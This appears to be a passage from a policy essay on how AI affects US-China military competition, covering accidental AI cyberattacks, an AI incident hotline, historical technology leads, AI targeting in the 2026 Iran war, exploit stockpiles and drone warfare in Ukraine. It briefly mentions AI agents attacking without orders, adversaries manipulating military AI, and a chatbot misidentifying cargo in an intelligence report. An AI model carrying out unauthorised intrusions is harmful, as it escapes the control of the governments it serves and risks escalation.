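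States have tolerated unintended damage before. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, causing damage that American officials put at about $10 billion. Western governments publicly blamed Russia months later, and then responded with sanctions and indictments. But nobody had to decide within minutes whether the attack was the start of a war.

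Attacks that nobody ordered also damage signalling. A government might break into a military network and leave obvious traces as a warning, or stop an operation halfway to show that it is willing to de-escalate. Neither message works if the other side thinks an AI agent may have done it by chance. Lonergan argues that delegating decisions to machines can make a threat more credible, because the machine will carry it out, but that it also undermines the promise to hold back if the rival complies.

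Automated defences could turn one mistake into an exchange of attacks. BOL News describes a scenario in which a defensive AI system responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an intentional attack and retaliates before officials understand what happened. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) describes another possibility, that an enemy deliberately disrupts or manipulates a military AI system. Investigators might then have to consider whether the country that owned the system was itself a victim.

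AI can also mislead officials without a cyberattack. CNN reported in September 2026 that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of an intelligence report prepared with a chatbot. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which recounts CNN's report, an analyst with Special Operations Command Pacific asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and it wrongly identified the material as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding as a standard report, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials cancelled the operation.

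The story is plausible but unconfirmed. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard, says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command did not immediately respond. Both articles repeat CNN's reporting, so neither independently confirms it. If the story is accurate, people caught the error in time, which supports keeping them involved. But people had also passed along the flawed intelligence, perhaps because it looked like any other report.

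### Rules and hotlines

Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have tried to draft limits that the US and Chinese governments could both accept. According to BOL News's report on their proposals, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes similar limits, with protection for energy, finance and health care. He also wants the countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both could claim to have it while giving their machines very different amounts of autonomy.

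These rules would help most against attacks that nobody ordered, provided that governments can control their own systems. They would do little to stop a government that wanted to attack a power grid, since a human could approve the attack, and the other side couldn't easily check whether one had. A rule against attacking certain targets would be easier to monitor, because the victim can see what the intruder hit, but each government would have to give up access to those targets that it may be saving for a war. Neither government has formally adopted the proposals.

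Jiang also suggested a military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to something similar. China's commerce ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, Khaleej Times reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The next round of dialogue was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

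As the leaders prepared to meet again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI incident channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accident that shuts down a hospital.

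The threshold affects how credible the warnings are. A government that calls only after its rival has found the damage will say it was an accident whether or not that is true. A call before the rival has noticed anything is much more convincing, because a real attacker would reveal its access by calling. A low threshold like Triolo's would produce more of these early calls. But it would also require companies to reveal embarrassing failures to a foreign power, along with technical details that might help its hackers. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

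A hotline also has to work when relations are at their worst. BOL News reports that experts have doubted how well the existing US-China military channel would perform in a fast-moving crisis. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, but a hotline can help only if someone answers and is authorized to pass the message on.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without it (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go beyond Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Czech news site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*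 that China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control without mentioning specific limits on military systems. Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

The same uncertainty applies to cyberattacks. One approval could cover thousands of automated intrusions, and nobody has said whether an intrusion counts as a major military operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the understanding is more useful as a statement that both leaders see the danger than as a limit on their armed forces.

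The working-level talks were supposed to fill in such details. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place.

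## How technological leads have turned into strategic outcomes

If the United States or China gained a clear lead in AI, and its rival neither sabotaged nor copied the technology in time, the leader would still have to use that lead to get what it wanted. States with better technology have often failed to do so. They can fail at any of four steps: inventing the technology first, adopting it at scale, winning battles with it, and getting the political result they fought for.

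The chances multiply, as they did for Wohlstetter's hurdles. If a state has an 80 per cent chance at each of the first three steps but only a 20 per cent chance of turning victory in battle into the settlement it wants, it succeeds at all four about 10 per cent of the time. Technology that made the first three steps certain would raise the overall chance only to 20 per cent. A state can sometimes skip the fighting if its rival gives in beforehand, and nuclear weapons seem the technology most likely to make a rival do so.

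### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and had no nuclear rival until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The greatest success of this monopoly came in its first month, when Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Historians still argue over whether the bombs mattered more than the Soviet declaration of war that came between them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count Japan's surrender as a plausible success for a nuclear threat and attribute it partly to surprise. Japan's leaders had chosen to fight on without expecting such a weapon, whereas later opponents knew about the bomb before they chose to resist.

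Over the next four years, the United States made few gains that anyone can trace to its atomic monopoly. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade. President Truman later said he had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The monopoly may have done more to deter an attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin wanted to attack.

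The United States' early atomic advantage was smaller than it looked, because adoption lagged far behind invention. This is a reason to doubt that the country simply chose not to use its advantage, as some say. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it had two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None of the 50 was assembled, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble each one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a Pentagon study, the Harmon report, concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

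The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. Three weeks after the Soviet test, which the US government had not yet announced, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had helped shorten the lead, and the bomb largely copied the American plutonium design. A government that expects its AI lead to last for years may be making the same mistake, since models are easy to steal.

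### Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

Once both superpowers had nuclear weapons, strategists began to argue about whether having more of them helped. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig thinks it does. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states, drawn from 20 crises, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, reports that the superior state was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals. His explanation is that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one, which lets it bid higher in Fearon's auction, so its opponent backs down first.

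In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. A state makes a compellent threat to get a rival to change what it is doing, such as to leave a territory, and a deterrent threat to keep a rival from acting in the first place. Several states sometimes made a threat together, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs, and its threat succeeded in only ten of them.

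| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers with nuclear weapons against those without | 20% | 32% |
| Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over the target against all others | 16% | 33% |
| Challengers with nuclear weapons against those without, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| The same adjusted comparison, for targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |

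Sechser and Fuhrmann claim that nuclear weapons don't detectably help threats succeed, not that they make threats less effective. The adjusted gap between 29 and 41 per cent is small enough to be due to chance. Their explanation is that a threat to use nuclear weapons over a hostage or a strip of land is hard to believe. For example, American threats failed to free the crew of the USS *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968 or the embassy hostages from Iran in 1979.

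The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig looks only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and asks who won. Sechser and Fuhrmann include states with and without nuclear weapons, but count a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force. By that standard the American ultimatum to Iraq over Kuwait in 1990 failed, even though the United States then won the war. Sechser and Fuhrmann also object that the crisis database Kroenig used records victories in cases where nobody made a threat. In 1964 Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the database counts this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, which had only denounced the operation.

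Both studies face a selection problem. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes, and in 60 of them the opponent gives way before any explicit threat. Threats then work on eight of the 40 more stubborn opponents who remain. A state without nuclear weapons also has 100 disputes, but only 20 opponents give way early, and threats work on 26 of the other 80. The nuclear state's threats succeed 20 per cent of the time and the other state's nearly a third of the time, yet the nuclear state gets its way in 68 disputes and the other in 46. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this with a statistical model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works, and their conclusion hardly changed. But such a model depends on assumptions about disputes that never became visible.

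Downes and Glaser think that both camps study too many cases in which nuclear weapons played no part. They count only demands backed by a nuclear threat, spoken or implied, and find just ten since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and during the Cuban missile crisis, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, though the three successes do rule out the view that nuclear threats never work. Japan is absent from the table's success rates because Sechser and Fuhrmann's data exclude states already at war.

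Kroenig's result looks the weaker of the two. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins et al. re-analysed his data and call the finding "extremely unrobust" because it depends on how he classified the cases and which statistical model he chose. They find no good evidence that superiority matters, and point to an assured second-strike capability instead. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser argues that Kroenig has not answered the older objection that superiority means little when each side can destroy the other. Knowing that the enemy will lose more may not reassure a leader who expects to lose dozens of cities.

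An AI lead that left the rival's nuclear forces intact would therefore probably bring its holder less than advocates of racing expect. It might still help below the nuclear level. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a nuclear power can sometimes coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory, for example by seizing an island, and better AI would make that threat stronger. But the attacker has to hold back enough to avoid nuclear escalation, which makes winning harder. The paper predicts that opportunities to do this successfully will be rare.

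### Why inventors often lose their lead

Britain commissioned HMS *Argus*, the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918. For about the next 20 years the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft, and many admirals saw carriers mainly as scouts for their battleships. Japan learned to use carriers together as a striking force, and in December 1941 aircraft from six Japanese carriers crippled the American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains such reversals by how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. Poor countries can't afford expensive weapons, but even the leading power can fail to adopt weapons that require a new kind of organisation, because officers who built their careers on the old way of fighting have good reasons to defend it.

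An army that has adopted new weapons may still use them badly, or meet an enemy who knows how to survive them. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked German positions east of Caen, in Normandy, with three armoured divisions after some 2,000 bombers had struck the defences. They lost several hundred tanks and advanced only about seven miles. The Germans had spread their defences over many miles, hidden their guns and kept reserves in the rear. In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle uses the battle to argue that how armies employ their forces matters more than how many weapons they have or how modern those weapons are. Biddle thinks better weapons mostly harm armies that don't take such precautions. By that logic, AI that finds targets faster should do far more damage to an exposed enemy than to one that disperses and hides.

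In the late 1980s Japan made about half of the world's semiconductors, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread through a wider range of industries in the United States, which had many more people trained in software and computing. If he is right, the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one that builds the best model. That country may not be the United States. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported by The Cipher Brief, ranks it 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Singapore. A country's size also matters, since a high adoption rate does not make Singapore a great power.

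These three theories give a leading state reasons to worry, but *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become harder to copy. It compares two attempts at imitation. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had its own version in service about three years later. China spent roughly two decades developing the J-20 stealth fighter, and even with American secrets stolen by its hackers, it had to fit early aircraft with Russian engines. Modern weapons have so many interacting parts that much of the knowledge needed to build them exists only in the experience of engineers who have built them, and hackers cannot steal that. This barrier held for a long time, but it has weakened now that China builds J-20s in quantity with its own engines.

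AI combines the easy and hard cases. Models are easy to copy, but the machines that make the chips to run them are among the most complex products in the world, and China has struggled to reproduce them for the same reasons it struggled with jet engines. The American lead is therefore fragile in models and much more secure in compute.

### Precise weapons and imprecise results

American wars since 1991 show what happens when a country gets past the first three steps. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States combined guided bombs, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation on an unprecedented scale, and the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Biddle attributes the low losses to this technology combined with Iraqi mistakes, such as leaving tanks in poorly dug positions with no scouts ahead to warn them. The share of weapons that were guided grew in each of the next three wars.

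| War | Share of American bombs and missiles that were guided | Military result | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | About 8% | The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after a ground war of 100 hours | Kuwait regained its independence, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 30% | Serbia withdrew its forces after 78 days of bombing | Kosovo escaped Serbian rule, with foreign troops to keep the peace |
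| Afghanistan, 2001 | About 60% | The Taliban lost Kabul within six weeks | The Taliban returned to power in 2021 |
| Iraq, 2003 | About 68% | Baghdad fell in three weeks | Years of insurgency and civil war followed |

Political results did not improve as the weapons did, partly because the aims grew. Bombs and tanks can force an army to leave Kuwait, but Afghans and Iraqis had to accept new governments, and a more accurate bomb does little to persuade them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, similarly contrasts fairly quick successes such as Grenada, Panama and the 1991 war with the longer wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where shifting objectives contributed to less decisive results.

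Military dominance also did not make fighting unnecessary. Sechser and Fuhrmann list American threats to Iraq in 1990, Serbia in 1998 and Afghanistan in 2001 among the threats that failed. All three governments refused American demands even though they could see how strong the United States was.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Three recent American campaigns test whether cyber operations and AI have changed this pattern. In June 2025 the United States joined an Israeli bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. Trinkunas and Lin cite reporting that Cyber Command supported the American strikes, though officials kept the details secret. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) explains that Iran had declared the Isfahan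 plant the day before the bombing began. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it on the day of the first attacks. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material.

Before the attacks the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost every day, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for a bomb. By its usual yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for ten if Iran enriches it further. The IAEA can no longer confirm where the uranium is. The campaign wrecked factories but left outsiders knowing less about what remained, a mixed result similar to that of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again. Trump has said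 repeatedly that the aim was to prevent an Iranian bomb, so he evidently did not think the first campaign had been enough.

The second campaign took place in Venezuela in January 2026, when American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in a raid that the US government says included cyber operations. His vice-president took over. The raid quickly achieved its immediate aim, but removing one man is a narrow goal, more like those of 1991 than those of 2003. The government has disclosed too little about the cyber operations to show how much they contributed.

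The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the best test of AI. During Operation Epic Fury, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from hundreds of sources and recommends targets. Anthropic's Claude models supplied part of the system's reasoning. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. Another officer said it had cut the time needed to warn pilots of Iranian threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

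Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University cited by the Greek news site Newsbeast, compares the US campaign in Iran with the war against Islamic State, in which a coalition took six months to carry out about 2,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria. The United States struck that many targets in Iran in four days. At the coalition's pace, striking 13,000 targets would have taken more than three years. AI can explain only part of the difference, because Islamic State's fighters hid among civilians, while Iran had many fixed military sites that could be found by satellite. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) adds that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how well Maven had performed, so outsiders have largely inferred its role from the pace of the strikes.

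The strikes' results are harder to measure. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and his son replaced him. Cooper said the United States had reached its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that on 4 December Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until Washington met all seven of Iran's conditions.

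Cooper's claim may still be true, since Iran may be much weaker than it was. Trump argues that a naval blockade of Iranian ports is now enough to contain the country without a deal. But a weaker Iran can still lay mines and attack tankers, which requires neither a large air force nor advanced AI. The war also reduced support at home for the leaders who started it, and both Trump and Vice-President JD Vance have acknowledged that it probably contributed to Republican losses in the November midterm elections.

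Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. Targeting software is built to find as many valuable targets as possible, and someone else has to judge whether hitting them will end the war. Speed also does political damage when the targets are wrong. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its findings. There is little sign from earlier wars that the technology prevents such mistakes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the first American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

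The U.S. campaign against Iran stalled at the last of the four steps. Iran should have been an easier opponent than China, because it had no nuclear weapons and a far weaker air force. But Iran is one case, the war is not over, and the United States might have done worse without AI.

### How large the AI lead is

Estimates usually put the American lead over China in AI at well under a year. Most compare the best American models with open models, which anyone can download and many of which come from Chinese companies. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that open models were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The Cipher Brief puts open Chinese models three to six months behind, a gap that DeepSeek acknowledged when it released its V4 model. The Cipher Brief also cites a broader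 Epoch estimate of about seven months.

These figures measure time, so the same lag can mean a small or a large difference in ability. The measured lag also depends on which test is used and which models are public. Developers can train a model to do well on a popular test. Carlos Perez, a security researcher, told The Cipher Brief that China has unreleased models. American companies have them too, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than it appears.

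None of these estimates compares the two countries' armed forces. The lead that matters in a war depends on how long each side takes to put a model into service:

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Suppose American companies are four months ahead of Chinese companies, but American forces need 24 months to adopt a new model and Chinese forces need 18. China would then have equivalent AI in service two months before the United States. If American forces needed only 12 months, they would be ten months ahead. A much larger difference in how long the two militaries take to adopt AI can easily outweigh a lead of a few months between laboratories, but nobody has published good measurements of adoption time for either military.

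The United States seems to take a long time to turn AI technology into usable military capability. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's main obstacle is getting from a prototype to a system that commanders trust, because battlefield AI needs clean data, secure places to run and clear rules about who may use it. Many military AI systems also stop working without an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. The US Army began a project to address this in March 2026, but is still at an early stage.

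Politics can also stop adoption. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, but it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic's model, one of the best in the United States, was then part of Maven, the main US targeting system, which the country was using in a war. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon was considering Google, xAI and OpenAI as replacements.

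China may avoid disputes of this kind because its government has more power over companies. But its forces have not fought a major war since 1979, and teaching officers when to trust software is much harder than giving orders to the company that makes it. The record of Chinese adoption consists mostly of announcements, which are weak evidence of how Chinese AI would perform in combat.

### What changes if AI speeds up its own adoption

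In all of these historical cases, people had to do the work of adopting the technology, but AI might do some of that work. It could write the software that connects old equipment to new, run thousands of simulated battles to work out tactics, and explain a system to the soldiers who use it. Each of the barriers would then be lower. An army could copy software to acquire some of the organisational skill that Horowitz describes, and a country could use AI to make up for a shortage of trained engineers, which Ding thinks held Japan back. AI might even help a follower rediscover the practical knowledge that Gilli and Gilli think protects complex weapons from imitation, which would shorten the leader's advantage.

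Maven offers some early evidence. The Pentagon started it in 2017 as an experiment in sorting drone footage. Google left the project after its employees protested, and Palantir later took over as the main contractor. Language models then let people query the system in ordinary English, which opened it to many more users. Newsbeast reports that it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and, by analysts' estimates, close to 50,000 around the start of the Iran war. If those figures are right, the number of users more than doubled in about a year, after eight years of slower growth. But the figures don't measure how well people use Maven, and some of the increase may have come from orders to adopt it.

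Faster adoption would also give the follower less warning. If both countries need 24 months to field a new model and China is four months behind, Chinese engineers can study an equivalent model for 20 months before American forces have theirs in service. If both need only two months, American forces will have the model in service two months before China has an equivalent to study. China fields its model four months after the United States in both cases, but only the faster adoption would recreate the surprise that Downes and Glaser think helped in 1945, and it would do so with every new model.

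Some parts of adoption would remain slow. Factories still have to build missiles and ships, legislatures have to approve budgets, and commanders will want proof before they stake lives on a new system. Cyber operations avoid most of these delays. The political step, in which people in another country decide to give in, is the hardest to speed up. AI helped the United States strike Iran faster than its leaders could choose new aims for the war, and faster adoption would make that problem worse.

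## Whether coordination, precision and adaptability outweigh stockpiles

In early 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, told the country's drone troops that "modern war is won not by mass, but by intelligence, speed and accuracy". Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that Ukraine made about 4 million drones in 2025 and was aiming for 7 million in 2026, so it was still pursuing mass as well. But if Fedorov is even partly right, counting a rival's weapons is a poor way to judge how a war with it would go.

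Coordination means linking sensors, commanders, weapons and allies so that information or products from one soon become useful to the others. Precision is the effect a force gets from each weapon or operation. Adaptability is how fast a force changes after its enemy does. Hardly anyone disputes that these three qualities make a given stock of weapons more effective. The stronger claim is that they can compensate for a lack of weapons.

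A hundred weapons that hit 50 per cent of the time do as much damage as a thousand that hit 5 per cent of the time. But if the enemy learns to stop nine in ten of the precise weapons, their hit rate also falls to 5 per cent, and the smaller force does only a tenth as much damage as the larger one. A small, precise force therefore has to keep adapting to stay precise.

AI could help with all of this. It can combine reports from many sensors and suggest which unit should fire, as Maven did in Iran. It can steer a cheap drone to its target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. That would be a big change, because most drones in Ukraine still depended on a link to a human pilot when Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* described the war in 2024. AI can also speed up the search for a counter to a new enemy weapon by sorting combat footage or testing designs in simulation.

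### Why stored cyber tools lose value

The claim fits cyber tools best. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to break into a system, and Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that it works only while the flaw exists. Unlike an artillery shell, which will still explode after ten years in a dry bunker, an exploit can become useless overnight if the software's maker repairs the flaw, perhaps without knowing that any government was using it.

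If a state stores 100 exploits and loses 20 per cent of those remaining each year, it has 80 after one year, 64 after two and about 33 after five. The 20 per cent is an assumption, but researchers have measured something close to it. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* presents RAND's analysis of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a private research group that served as a stand-in for a government. Their average life was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found and published 5.7 per cent of the flaws.

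| Yearly loss | Where the rate comes from | Left of 100 after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon's rate of rediscovery | 75 |
| 13.5% | Ablon's average life of 6.9 years, at a constant rate of loss | 48 |
| 20% | The assumption above | 33 |
| 50% | A guess at the effect of AI | 3 |

The assumed 20 per cent is probably too high for the years before AI, but it is not absurd. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that more than one party had discovered 12.7 per cent of them, rising to 21.9 per cent for Android. Those are shares of a dataset, not yearly rates. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that RAND's collection is small and may not be typical.

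AI has since made flaws much easier to find. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that through most of 2025, AI models had found previously unknown flaws only in the single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in early 2026, and Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay, guesses that Mythos and earlier methods together found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the software they examined. If a state had 100 exploits that all relied on such flaws, repairing the share that was found would leave it with 20 to 30. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* expects every serious intelligence service to rush to find new access as its old exploits stop working.

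Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) finds that AI has sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair, so on machines that nobody updates, an exploit can still work months or years after it stops being secret.

A state can also replace what it loses. If it finds 20 new exploits a year and loses 20 per cent of its stock annually, it can maintain a stock of 100. If the annual loss rises to 80 per cent and it still finds only 20, its stock shrinks to 25. To get back to 100, it must find 80 a year, and four-fifths of its exploits will then be less than a year old. Its strength then depends mainly on how fast it can find new flaws, rather than on what it stored in earlier years, which is the core of the argument for adaptability.

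Even so, poor states may not benefit. Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, argues that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers, probably in part because they can afford to keep replacing them. Great powers may also lose less than the table suggests. Baiardi and Sammartino, in *Cyber Warfare*, object that an exploit is only one part of a weapon, and that the owner can replace it and keep the rest of the attack system.

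### RAND's four competitions

RAND's main study of the question does not find that AI favours small, clever forces, the result we would expect if adaptability beat stockpiles everywhere. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six colleagues divide warfare into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence, and ask how each would change if human brainpower no longer limited what a force could do. The study is conceptual, based on simple models and historical cases, and they describe the results as preliminary.

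The study's most striking finding is that quantity could gain a significant edge over quality. It uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era, in which a force's strength is the quality of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. The number is squared because a bigger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the study's example from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51, a propeller fighter, but three P-51s for each jet were enough to match it, since 3² is 9.

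ScienceBlog also describes 300 excellent jets with the same ninefold advantage facing 950 simple drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, and by the same law about 300 of them survive. The study estimates that a robotic fighter would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. If the drones cost as much as the robotic fighter and the jets as much as J-20s, the drone fleet would cost about a third less than the jet fleet.

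That result depends on all the drones being able to fight at once. If they can attack only a few at a time, a force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than to their square, and it takes 2,700 drones to match the 300 jets, at nearly double the jets' cost. Range would also matter in the Pacific, since a low price doesn't help if the drone can't reach the battle. CSBA's *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* argues for expensive weapons on the grounds that they cause "virtual attrition", the strength an enemy loses when it has to hold forces back or divert them to protect itself.

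Cheap one-way drones can now hit with an accuracy that used to require a costly cruise missile, so militaries no longer have to choose between precision and mass the way they did in 1991. Horowitz calls this combination "precise mass".

The other contests offer more support for coordination and adaptability. AI helps hiders as well as finders, and the paper notes that no known method can always merge sensor data quickly, so extra computing power does not guarantee that the finder wins. On command, the paper favours letting local officers decide how to carry out their orders, because units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't, however clever its AI is. The paper predicts that cyber defence will gain in the long run, though some attacks will always succeed.

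According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, the study recommends that the United States invest more in both mass and deception, and plan for adaptive enemies rather than count on an unassailable lead in AI. On this view, stockpiles and adaptability are both necessary, since a force needs many expendable weapons and has to keep changing how it uses them.

### Precise mass in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test of these ideas because both sides have had years to adapt. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, reports that Ukraine made 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected to make more than 4.5 million in 2025, with about $23.5 billion in state funding to buy them. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* put the 2025 total nearer 4 million and expect 5 to 6 million in 2026. President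 Volodymyr Zelensky gives a much higher figure in TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. He says the country now makes 10 million a year, but the article describes this as capacity, meaning what factories could make with enough funding.

Russia has also turned to using weapons in large numbers. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025) reports a Ukrainian government initiative's count of more than 60,000 glide bombs, 2,400 missiles and 100,000 drones in 2025. A separate count found only about 15,000 drones in 2023 and 2024 combined.

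Most of Ukraine's drones are small first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot flies through the drone's own camera. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60 per cent of Russian losses to them. The figure comes from one side in the war, and it may also be too high because FPV drones, unlike shells, film their own hits, which makes those hits easier for crews to claim. But even if the true share were 40 per cent, a weapon that was barely used at the front before 2023 would account for a large part of Russian losses.

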